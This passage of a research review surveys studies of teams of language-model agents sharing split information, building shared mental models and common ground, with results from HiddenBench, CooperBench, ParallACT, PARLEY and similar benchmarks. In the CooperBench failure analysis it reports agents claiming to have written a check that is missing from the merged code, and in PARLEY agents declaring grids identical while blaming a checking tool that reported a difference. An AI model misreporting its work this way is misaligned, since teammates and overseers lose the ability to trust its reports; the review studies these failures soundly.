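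The third condition in the table is a protocol that Li and colleagues designed as a practical remedy. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The agents still don't learn that their information differs. A third model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, improved from 4.3% to 74.3%.

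The protocol may have succeeded partly because the agents had room to share every fact. The evacuation task has 11 distinct facts, and four agents that each share up to two facts in each of two rounds can share 16, enough to cover them all if the agents avoid repeating each other. Agents on a software team that have each read thousands of lines of code could not share everything they had read and would have to judge which facts mattered. The protocol also combines sharing with criticism, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

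Criticism alone had mixed effects. Li and colleagues instructed some agents in four-agent teams to dissent. One dissenter raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% in GPT-4.1 teams and from zero to 27.8% in GPT-5-mini teams, but lowered it from 88.9% to 30.6% in Gemini-2.5-Flash teams. A dissenter can keep a team from settling too early, but can also disrupt one that was already exchanging facts well. The evidence from people is more favourable. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more emotional conflict.

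### Tasks built to mislead, and newer models

HiddenBench measures what happens when the shared facts are misleading, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 was told to make the shared facts misleading and wrote 200 candidate tasks. Li and colleagues kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% when each agent had only its own. They added five tasks from earlier research on people and three of their own. The gap between low scores with partial information and high scores with full information is therefore partly built into the benchmark, but the accuracy after discussion is not.

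In many real tasks, each agent's share of the evidence supports the same answer as all the evidence together. Stasser and Titus note that a group in this situation can reach the right decision by following its members' first preferences. The agents in HiddenBench also have no files to search and no coordinator, so its results apply best to teams that discuss and vote.

The 15 models are well out of date, but the gap persists in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model that Babu and colleagues tested on HiddenBench. Teams chose the right answer on 7.7% of tasks before discussion and 43.1% after speaking in a fixed order, compared with 95.4% when the agents had all the facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 38.4% after discussion and 90.7% with all the facts. Both models did far better when a controller chose who spoke and what kind of contribution to request.

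Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran HiddenBench in August and September 2026 on nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Discussion produced large gains, but the agents knew that each of them had a private fact, and their reply form had a line for choosing a private fact to disclose. The gains can't be attributed to better models alone, because the form removed much of the task's original difficulty.

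Mansuri and colleagues use a simple model to explain when a team can recover from a wrong majority. It depends on three rates:

- c, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer.
- a is how often an agent that does so also adopts the answer privately.
- γ is the net rate at which agents that keep to their own answer in public move from wrong to right when they see disagreement.

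When almost every agent is wrong, the small fraction that is right is multiplied each round by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where c is how often agents withhold disagreement. This fraction grows only if the multiplier is above 1, which requires c < γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, the team can recover only if agents withhold disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

On HiddenBench, the gain from discussion shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to this threshold. When Mansuri and colleagues made every agent publicly repeat the majority's answer, the gain almost disappeared. Making every public answer match the private one helped only GPT-4o-mini, since the other three models tested already gave matching answers. The withholding rate counts agents that changed their minds because of new evidence as well as those that hid their opinions. The theoretical model underestimates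 how often teams recover because it cannot represent a private fact reaching the group, which is the main way teams succeed in a hidden profile.

Mansuri and colleagues used a second measure, recording how often teams shared enough evidence to settle the question and how often those that did so answered correctly. Since teams almost never succeeded without enough evidence, accuracy is roughly the product of these two rates. In a task about choosing between job candidates, GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence more often than models that reason before answering, but was less often correct once it had. The reasoning models tended to disclose facts that supported their own answers, much as Stasser and Titus's model predicts for people. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested with and without it.

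### When agents know that the information is split

In many agent teams, the agents know that the information is divided among them. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent in teams of 2 to 100 an equal share of the data for tasks such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 36.9% of runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, even teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the success rate that a single agent achieved with all the data.

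Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange enough information but fail to put it together, the opposite of Li and colleagues' diagnosis. Their main evidence is that partial scores exceeded success rates. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average partial score of 88.0% and a success rate of 62.0%. But the partial score on these tasks is the fraction of agents whose answers were close to correct, and a run counts as successful only if every agent is exactly right. A single agent that missed one message could produce such a gap. On sorting tasks, even a list in random order earns some partial credit. The scores show that agents do worse when the data is split among them, but not that the agents had the information they needed.

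Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested two agents planning a menu, each with part of the information about the guests' tastes and the ingredients in stock. When all the information was numerical, GPT-5.1 teams earned 95.6% of the maximum reward, close to the 96.7% earned by a single agent with all the information. When the tastes were given as incomplete, overlapping descriptions in words, the teams' reward fell to 56.0%, compared with 90.7% for the single agent. Most of this loss came from the 40% of team menus that could not be made from the ingredients in stock and so earned nothing. The other menus averaged about 93% of the maximum reward. The teams apparently lost track of the stock more than of the guests' tastes.

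A team can lose information and still do better than a single agent that has all of it. In a task about assigning jobs under limited resources, GPT-4.1-mini teams with calculation tools earned 68.0% of the maximum, while a single agent with the same tools and all the information earned 44.8%. Babu and colleagues found something similar on travel-planning tasks. Averaged over 12 models, teams were right 49.8% of the time after discussion, compared with 36.6% when the agents had all the facts but could not discuss them. Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion gives agents a chance to catch errors.

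## Shared mental models: the same picture of the task

In a hidden profile, a team fails because facts don't reach the agents that need them. A team can also fail because the agents' parts of the work don't fit together, even when each agent has all the facts for its own part. Suppose one agent writes a function that returns a list, and another writes code that expects a dictionary from it. The two agents have different pictures of the same program, even though neither is wrong about who knows what. Psychologists study such mismatches under the name "shared mental models".

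A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to explain and predict what it will do. In a 1993 chapter, *Shared Mental Models in Expert Team Decision Making*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse applied the idea to teams. Expert crews often coordinate with very little talk, and the chapter's explanation is that members with similar models can predict what the others will do and need. It distinguishes four kinds of model:

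- The equipment model covers how the tools work and where they fail. In a software team, this includes what happens when two people change the same line.
- The task model covers what the work requires, such as what a function should return.
- The team interaction model covers who does what, in what order, and who tells whom.
- The team model covers what the other members know, how skilled they are and how they tend to behave.

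Researchers usually measure how similar team members' models are by asking each member to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, then correlating the ratings. Mathieu and colleagues did this in a study, published in 2000, of 56 two-student teams flying missions in a combat flight simulator. They combined the four kinds of model into two, one of the task and one of the team. Teams whose members had more similar models of either kind worked together better and performed better, and the better teamwork accounted for the link between similarity and performance.

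DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined studies of this kind in a 2010 meta-analysis. Teams whose members had more similar mental models tended to perform better, however similarity was measured. Similarity was associated with better teamwork only when the measure captured how members connect concepts, not just which concepts they hold. Most of this evidence is correlational, so working well together may cause some of the similarity.

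A team usually needs both transactive memory, which requires members to know different things, and shared mental models, which require them to know the same things. In the web shop, only the payments agent has to know the refund limit, but every agent that handles an order has to use the same format for order numbers. The two concepts overlap in the team model, since a directory of who knows what works best when all members have the same one.

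The two explanations imply different repairs, however. If agents fail because they lack a common picture of the task, giving all of them the same specification should help, and failures should be concentrated where one agent's work meets another's. If they fail because they don't know whom to ask, a short list of which agent has what information should help about as much as the full specification.

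### Agreeing and being right

Two agents can have the same picture of a task and both be wrong, so similarity is distinct from accuracy. Similarity is how closely team members' mental models match each other, and accuracy is how closely those models match the facts or an expert's model. Lim and Klein measured both in a 2006 field study of 71 military teams and found that each predicted team performance.

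| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar** | Both agents know that the username is a phone number | Both agents take the username to be an e-mail address |
| **Different** | One agent returns a list and the other expects a dictionary, and either design would have been acceptable | One agent takes the username to be an e-mail address and the other a full name |

On questions with one right answer, accuracy guarantees some similarity. If one agent answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly and another answers a fraction *b* correctly, they must agree on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them. Two agents that each answer 90% of the questions correctly therefore agree on at least 80%. The reverse doesn't hold, because two agents can give the same wrong answer to every question.

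Many questions in software have several acceptable answers, such as what to call a parameter or whether to return a list. Two agents can therefore choose differently without either being wrong, as in the bottom left cell of the table. Individual skill does not remove these differences, because even a better programmer cannot know which acceptable option a colleague chose.

Copies of one model are a hard case for the theory. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong one of two designs 20% of the time. If two agents err independently, they disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and are both wrong 4% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same choice, they never disagree and are both wrong 20% of the time. Their mental models are identical, but the team has lost the disagreements that might have prompted someone to check. Real copies fall between these two cases, since their contexts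 differ and their outputs vary by chance.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *CollabSim*. They ran agents through four classic experiments on human groups and, after every action, asked each agent how confident it was that the team shared an understanding of the task. In the standard condition of a hidden-profile task, every final vote by the Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama-4 agents was wrong, yet their average confidence was 0.83 and 0.94 out of 1, respectively. The voting scores are all multiples of one third, so each is probably based on very few votes, and the agents may have chosen different wrong candidates. The result is still a reason not to treat an agent's report of shared understanding as evidence of accuracy.

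### Two agents changing the same code

The most detailed evidence on agents with mismatched pictures of their task comes from software. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and they usually touch the same lines or depend on each other. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each task to show that the features are compatible.

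Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message the other agent at any time, and the software adds each message to the receiving agent's context at that agent's next step. When both have finished, the software merges the two versions and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of them. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

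| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

These percentages come from the counts of solved tasks that Khatua and colleagues give in an appendix. In the main text they round the success rate of the two best models to 25%, about half that of a single agent. Across the five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents, or 41% fewer after adjusting for task difficulty. The loss was greatest on moderately difficult tasks, perhaps because single agents also fail on the hardest ones.

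The same model wrote the code in both conditions, so coding ability doesn't explain the loss. Khatua and colleagues added two checks in a later version of the paper, which they presented at a conference in October 2026. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for agents, so dividing the work need not reduce success so much.

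On 46 tasks from three of the task sets, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must be easier than most, given how well the pairs did. Some decline is expected if each extra agent brings another feature that can fail. If every agent had the same independent chance of success, 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. If failures instead came from independent clashes between pairs of agents, success would fall to 32% and then 10%, because the number of pairs rises from one to three to six. The results lie between the two predictions, so adding an agent seems to reduce success by more than the risk of one more faulty feature would, but by less than independent clashes between every pair would.

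### Where to edit and what to build

The agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages, yet pairs that could communicate solved no more tasks than pairs that couldn't. The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two versions change the same lines differently and software can't merge them automatically.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what the code should do. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers, an average of 32.6 per run compared with 22.5 for the other pairs. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. But two agents can avoid conflicts by editing different parts of a file and still write code that doesn't work together.

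In one example, two agents each had to add an option to a filter in Jinja, a program that fills in templates for web pages. The filter groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1's option, `case_sensitive`, determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group. It should have been off by default, to match how Jinja sorts. Agent 2's option reverses the order of the groups. Both options had to go into the same function's list of inputs, where even edits to neighbouring lines can cause a merge conflict.

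The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and who would edit first. Agent 1 mentioned the correct default. Agent 2 included both options in its version to avoid a conflict and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed. In the 1993 chapter's terms, they had a similar team interaction model but different task models. Khatua and colleagues argue that one message stating the exact default and asking Agent 2 to copy it would have prevented the failure.

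The agents' instructions probably encouraged this imbalance. They told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to coordinate by giving exact file paths and line numbers, and one repeated that any overlapping change would cause a conflict. None told them to agree on names, default values or what a function should return. Khatua and colleagues arrived at these instructions by fixing the failures they saw in earlier versions, and conclude that better wording brings only marginal gains, but they don't report a version that asks for agreement on behaviour.

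The scoring method is another reason why fewer conflicts did not lead to more success. If an ordinary merge didn't produce working code, the software tried keeping both agents' lines, then used a small language model to resolve any remaining conflicts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved before and after these repairs.

| Model | No messages, ordinary merge | No messages, after repairs | With messages, ordinary merge | With messages, after repairs |
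|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 16.7% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 14.9% | 7.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.9% | 14.7% | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 1.5% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by almost half. The repairs erased this advantage because they fixed much the same conflicts that the messages had prevented. Talking about line numbers was therefore useful, but simple software could do the same job. Neither the messages nor the software addressed the failures that remained, which fits Khatua and colleagues' account.

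### What went wrong in 50 runs

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | Share | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly states what it is doing, and the other works as if this were not happening | Agent B announces where it will insert a list of filters, and Agent A writes its code as if B's would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent doesn't do what it promised | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and later reports it done, but the check is missing from the merged code |
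| Communication | 26% | Agents fail to share information or answer each other | One agent asks "Which approach would you prefer?" and gets no reply |

Missing information can explain the phone login failure, where the supervisor never received the username rule, but it doesn't easily explain the largest group, the expectation failures. In those, the partner's plan had reached the agent's context, so the agent "knew" it in the sense used here, but its code didn't reflect it. The team had shared the information but still lacked a shared model, so it isn't obvious that more messages would help.

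Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible with users who may be trying to mislead them. An agent working in a separate copy of the code can't check what its partner says it has written, so it may rely on the code it can see instead. They didn't test this hypothesis.

The commitment failures fit the concept less well. An agent that reports a check it never wrote gives its partner a false picture, but the original error may be an ordinary coding mistake. The percentages are also uncertain, since they correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, and the researchers report no measure of how often two readers would choose the same cause. The 96% agreement they report between people and a language model is for a different set of labels, which describe visible symptoms such as duplicated work. They also did not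 look for the same behaviour in successful runs. If agents often ignore each other's plans and succeed anyway, the expectation failures would be less informative than they seem.

Khatua and colleagues found a few habits in the successful runs that were largely absent from the failed ones. Agents divided the work and both confirmed the division, assigned each other exact ranges of lines, or offered a choice between two fully specified plans. Each habit gave the partner something definite to act on.

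### Newer models

The models in the first CooperBench experiments date from 2025, and the gap persists in at least one newer model. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organizing agents, reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent solved 26, two agents in the benchmark's standard arrangement solved 13, and two agents using the Relic system solved 28. All three setups used the same model, so the loss depends heavily on how the agents' work is organized. On the full benchmark, excluding tasks the researchers treated as broken, Relic pairs solved 371 of 469 tasks, and the best earlier arrangement of two equal partners solved 277.

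Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models on a harder benchmark, ParallACT. Each agent works for a different programmer, and the programmers may not know of each other, so the agents aren't quite a team, but one program can always satisfy both requests. In complementary tasks, the two pieces of code have to connect, for example because one function uses another's output. In contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless the agents find a joint design. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, out of 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

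| Condition | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents in turn, the second starting from the first's code | 54% | 77% |

The open-weight models followed the same pattern. On contradictory tasks they averaged 60% for one agent and 19% for two unaware agents.

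Of the complementary failures, 53% merged cleanly but didn't work because the two halves differed on a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data. These cases fall in the bottom left cell of the earlier table, where each choice was acceptable but the two didn't match.

The condition in which both agents see both requests is close to a direct test of the theory, because both have the same information about the task. With this information and a message channel, Opus 4.8 pairs almost matched the single agent. The remaining gap, which Mediratta and colleagues emphasize, was only three of the 50 contradictory tasks. The gap was larger for the open-weight models, at 48% compared with 60%.

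However, some of the improvement may have come from abandoning teamwork. The instructions also told these agents to solve both problems together, and in 15% of the conversations one agent built everything while the other withdrew. In 85% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents decided who would own the disputed code. Runs with such a decision succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Seeing both requests may therefore have helped as much by producing a clear division of work as by giving the agents a common picture of the program.

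Newer models also seem to discuss the right things, whereas Khatua and colleagues found many vague or inaccurate messages. With Opus 4.8, 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks dealt with the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement about names, inputs or who would edit what. But agents read only 21–23% of messages before their first edit and left about a third unread. Unlike in CooperBench, agents had to check for messages, so part of the failure was that an agent did not yet have its partner's plan in context.

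Some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct joint design. One agent might cause a conflict by changing quotation marks or reordering lines, or each might leave the merging to the other. The agents in these runs had similar and accurate models of what to build, but they lacked an equally good model of how the merging software would treat their edits, which is part of the equipment model.

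### Attempts to measure a shared model

So far, these studies infer whether agents share a mental model from whether their code works. Measuring this directly would help separate mismatched understanding from other causes of failure.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, propose the Alignment Factor, a number between 0.01 and 1 that represents how well an agent understands a task. It starts at 0.3. Each time the agent receives a message, a language model with access to the full task estimates how much the message helped and adds up to 0.5. The agent's progress is then

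- effective progress = hours worked × Alignment Factor

An agent that works ten hours at a factor of 0.3 makes three hours of progress. A meeting raised the factor by 0.27 on average, which would increase the progress to 5.7 hours.

Lu and colleagues simulated software teams that had to weigh this benefit against the time spent communicating. On a task of medium difficulty, teams that took communication time into account finished in 13 hours, compared with 20 for teams that didn't communicate. This isn't evidence that shared understanding helps, because the formula makes work go faster whenever the factor rises. The more informative result is that the teams with the highest factor weren't always the quickest, because past a certain point additional understanding wasn't worth the time it took. On the complex task, teams that communicated freely reached a factor of 0.65 and took 28 hours, while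 teams that took communication time into account reached 0.55 and took under 25.

Despite its inspiration, the Alignment Factor scores one agent at a time against the task rather than measuring whether two agents' models match, so it is closer to accuracy than to similarity. Two agents with high scores could still choose different names for the same function. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee working code.

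Another approach is to look for specific mismatches in what team members say. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, sort them into four types:

- A belief contradiction is a case where one member believes something and another believes the opposite.
- A false belief conflicts with the known facts.
- An unsupported belief has nothing to confirm or refute it.
- An omission is a belief that one member has and another lacks.

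This is more useful than a single score because it separates similarity from accuracy. For example, if two agents both wrongly believe that the username is an e-mail address, they have a false belief but no contradiction between them.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz applied the scheme to 20 pairs of people playing a video game. In each pair, one person had descriptions of the targets and the other had the binoculars needed to find them. A language model identified 1,447 mismatches, most of them omissions. Pairs that averaged more mismatches in the first three rounds tended to have more in the fourth (r = 0.56), though this may only mean that some pairs had consistently more mismatches than others.

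Omissions are also the hardest type to interpret, because many are harmless or even desirable in a team that divides its knowledge. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz accept that a team may tolerate them if members can ask for what they need. A count of omissions is therefore not very informative unless it is limited to facts that both members need at the same time.

Detection isn't very reliable either. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave language models the transcripts of six conversations in which one person searched a building while another gave directions over an audio link. After each of the 1,142 utterances, the models had to state what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Human annotators with video of the search provided the correct answers. A language model counted the differences between these and the models' answers, finding about 3,400 for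 Claude Sonnet 4 and about 1,250 each for o3-mini and a small Gemma model. The answers of people who had only the transcripts contained nearly 1,600 differences.

These totals aren't a fair ranking, because each model judged its own answers. When the researchers checked the judgements for one conversation, 88% of o3-mini's were correct, 79% of Gemma's and 73% of Claude's. Claude also judged the human answers, and only 52% of those judgements were correct. The models are now out of date, and they had to work out where people were in a building from speech alone. Newer models reading software agents' messages may therefore do better.

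With agents, a developer can skip most of this inference by pausing two of them, copying their contexts and asking both copies the same question, without disturbing the run. In the Jinja task, the question could be whether `case_sensitive` is on by default. Comparing the two answers measures similarity, and comparing each with the specification measures accuracy. But as in the phone login, the question itself may prompt a better answer.

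Chen and colleagues take a step in this direction by asking agents questions after each action. They compare the agents' answers with software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. This could miss the differences that matter, because "on by default" and "off by default" differ by only one word.

### Agents that agreed not to cooperate

A team can share an accurate picture of the task and still get a bad result. In DayTrader, one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents repeatedly divide money between a private investment and a group fund. The private investment reliably doubles an agent's own money. The group fund can earn more in total, but all members share the proceeds equally.

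In one failed run, an agent noted that the others had "explicitly confirmed they are also prioritizing individual investments". The agents had described the doubling as too reliable to risk on the group. They had communicated clearly, and each correctly predicted what the others would do. This shared understanding made the group fund look even less attractive, since an agent that expects nobody else to contribute has little reason to contribute.

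In DayTrader, each agent has a private interest that conflicts with the group's. Agent teams as defined here have no such conflict, so the case doesn't explain failures like the phone login. But it undermines the idea that a shared mental model is good for a team whatever it contains. Agents with a common goal could similarly settle on a poor plan if each expects the others to follow it and none sees a benefit in changing alone.

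Chen and colleagues also gave agents instructions based on theories of teamwork, including shared mental models, to maintain a common understanding and keep track of their teammates. In the standard version of DayTrader, the share of investments that went to the group rose from 0% to 83% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and from 0% to 57% for Qwen3.6, but hardly changed for GPT-5.5. When agents with these instructions played in groups of nine, all four models cooperated less than in the standard version. Yet three of them reported slightly more confidence in their shared understanding, and Llama-4 reported the same level as before.

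The same instructions sometimes reduced accuracy. In the hidden-profile task with restricted messages, they lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 from 100% to 0%, though these percentages are again probably based on very few votes. Chen and colleagues judged from the logs that agents sometimes treated the theories as advice to be polite, and agreed early instead of finding out what the others knew.

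## Common ground: what one agent can take another to know

Two agents can understand a task the same way without either knowing that the other does. Suppose a developer had put the username rule in both the supervisor's and the phone agent's instructions, but told neither that the other had it. Their mental models would match, but the phone agent couldn't tell whether it still needed to explain the rule. They would lack common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation all know, know that the others know, and can therefore take for granted.

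The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a strict definition in 2002. A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Accepting something is weaker than believing it, so common ground can include working assumptions and can be false.

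The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991 how people build common ground, a process they called grounding. Their standard is more practical than Stalnaker's. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) summarize it in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* as requiring mutual belief "sufficient for current purposes". Two friends arranging lunch need less certainty than a pilot and an air traffic controller.

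### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

The coordinated-attack problem, a standard example in computer science, shows how two agents both knowing a fact differs from each knowing that the other knows it, and from common knowledge. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. General A sends General B a plan to attack at dawn.

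| Message delivered | What it achieves | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A's plan | Both know the plan | A doesn't know that B knows it |
| B's acknowledgement | Each knows that the other knows the plan | B doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived |
| A's reply to the acknowledgement | B knows that A knows that B knows the plan | A doesn't know that the reply arrived |

E*p* means that everyone knows *p*, and E²*p* means that everyone knows that everyone knows *p*. *p* is common knowledge when E*p*, E²*p*, E³*p* and so on, without end, are all true. Each delivered message adds one level, so no finite number of messages produces common knowledge.

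This matters if the generals want a guarantee. Suppose some exchange of messages ensured that they either both attack or both stay put, and that they stay put if no message arrives. Among the cases where they attack, take the one with the fewest deliveries. Whoever sent the last message to arrive cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without that message, or the sender would attack alone. Both would therefore attack after one fewer delivery, which is a contradiction, so no such exchange exists.

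In practice a high probability is usually enough. If the enemy captures one messenger in ten and General A sends three with the same plan, the chance that none arrives is one in a thousand.

Tasks also differ in how many levels they need. The phone login needs only one message, because the supervisor can act on the rule whether or not the phone agent knows the message arrived. A task needs more levels when one agent's action works only if the other agent acts too. For example, if the database and payments agents in the web shop have to switch to a new order-number format at the same moment, the agent that proposes a time should not switch until the other has confirmed it.

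The software that connects agents rarely loses messages, but an agent may not read them, or may lose them when the software shortens the agent's context. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents left about a third of messages unread. A shared transcript largely avoids the generals' problem, because if every agent knows that all of them read it, one message in it can establish every level of mutual knowledge at once.

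### How conversation builds common ground

In Clark and Brennan's account, a speaker's statement doesn't enter common ground until the listener has accepted it. If the phone agent tells the supervisor that the username is a phone number, the supervisor could acknowledge this, ask whether the number needs a country code, or reply that it will send the e-mail address. The last reply would reveal a misunderstanding, which the phone agent could then correct. Restating the rule is a better acknowledgement than "OK" because it can expose an error.

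Common ground differs from a shared mental model because it depends on what each agent can assume about the other. Privately giving each agent the same specification should therefore be enough to correct mismatched understandings of the task, but agents that lack common ground should do better still when each also learns that the other has it.

Language models have not always been good at grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which one person taught another, gave them emotional support or asked them for a donation, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next turn. The model's turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain an acknowledgement, a clarifying question or a follow-up question. Further tests suggested that training on people's preferences between answers made these grounding acts rarer.

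These results are three years old and concern conversations with people. They also show why counting questions isn't enough, since an agent that asks about everything wastes its partner's time. In the emotional support conversations, a prompt designed to fix the problem raised follow-up questions from 11% of turns to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%.

### Four puzzles with unequal information

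In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) tested grounding between agents with four puzzles based on psychology experiments. For each puzzle, they ran 100 conversations of up to 30 turns between two GPT-4o agents.

| Puzzle | What each agent can see and do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | One sees a sequence of four symbols; the other has to reproduce it without seeing it | 34% |
| Map | One sees a map with obstacles; the other moves without seeing it | 55% |
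| Grid | Both see the same grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
| Scene comparison | Each sees a picture with two different objects missing, and together they must find all four | 80% |

The average was 60.5%. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and very old by late-2026 standards, so the types of failure are more informative than the rates. Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in all 400 conversations, including the successful ones, and used software to group the 1,621 listed errors by similarity.

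| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 34.7% | A checking tool reports one remaining difference, and both agents declare that the grids match and blame the tool |
| Feedback integration | 21.2% | An agent resubmits a sequence of symbols that the software has already rejected |
| Grounding | 17.4% | An agent describes missing objects only as "some items near the towel" |
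| Progress tracking | 15.1% | An agent directs its partner into a second blocked move to the right soon after the first |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | The agent with the map sends its partner into an obstacle marked on it |
| Visual interpretation | 5.6% | An agent misreads the symbols on the grid |

Only the grounding failures fit the concept of common ground closely. In the verification example, the two agents agree with each other but are wrong, and an agent working alone could just as well misread a grid or repeat a rejected answer. The experiments did not include a single agent with all the information, so it is unclear how much of the 39.5% failure rate came from having to collaborate.

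Failures to use feedback appeared in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. Part of this difference is expected, because a pair that keeps failing receives more negative feedback and so has more chances to ignore it. Grounding failures appeared in 62.7% of unsuccessful conversations and 42.1% of successful ones. Verification failures were more common in successful conversations, perhaps because those pairs checked their work more often.

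Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions aimed at all six types of failure and ran 200 more conversations. Success rose to 70.5%, with gains on all four puzzles, though no single puzzle's gain is statistically significant. Much of the added text, such as the advice never to resubmit a rejected answer, would help an agent working alone. Only one of the six instructions told the agents to describe things precisely and confirm that they understood each other, so the overall gain is weak evidence that common ground in particular improves success.

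### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, include the comparison that PARLEY lacks. They built 32 tasks in which the necessary information can be split between two agents so that neither can find the answer alone. For each task,

- collaboration tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two copies of the same model with half each

The tasks are spatial (such as mazes), relational (such as questions about a family tree) or constraint-based (such as scheduling). Sun and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 50 runs for each model and task. On average, pairs lost about 28% of the single agent's score. Weaker models generally lost more, while pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents did slightly better than single agents on the constraint tasks.

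In another condition, a single agent received both halves in the same form a pair would see and had to merge them itself. This condition separates the difficulty of merging the information from the difficulty of doing so through conversation.

| Tasks | One agent, complete information | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
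| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On the spatial tasks, merging the halves accounts for 0.049 of the 0.322 lost, and dividing the work between two agents accounts for the other 85%. That share is 86% for relational tasks and 80% for constraint tasks. The models could usually combine the information when it was all in one context.

Sun and colleagues looked for four stages in each conversation, using a language model whose labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human experts:

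- Grounding, in a narrower sense than Clark and Brennan's, means that every claim can be traced to information one of the agents has.
- Querying means that at least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact.
- Integration means that an agent writes out the combined information before making the decisive claim.
- Re-derivation means that the agent receiving a proposed answer works through it again before the conversation ends.

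All four were more common in successful conversations. At least two were missing in 67% of failures, while 13% of failures had all four. In a typical conversation without querying, two GPT-4o-mini agents each had six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing clues and drawing conclusions, never asked each other for anything, and got one of the 12 parts of the answer right.

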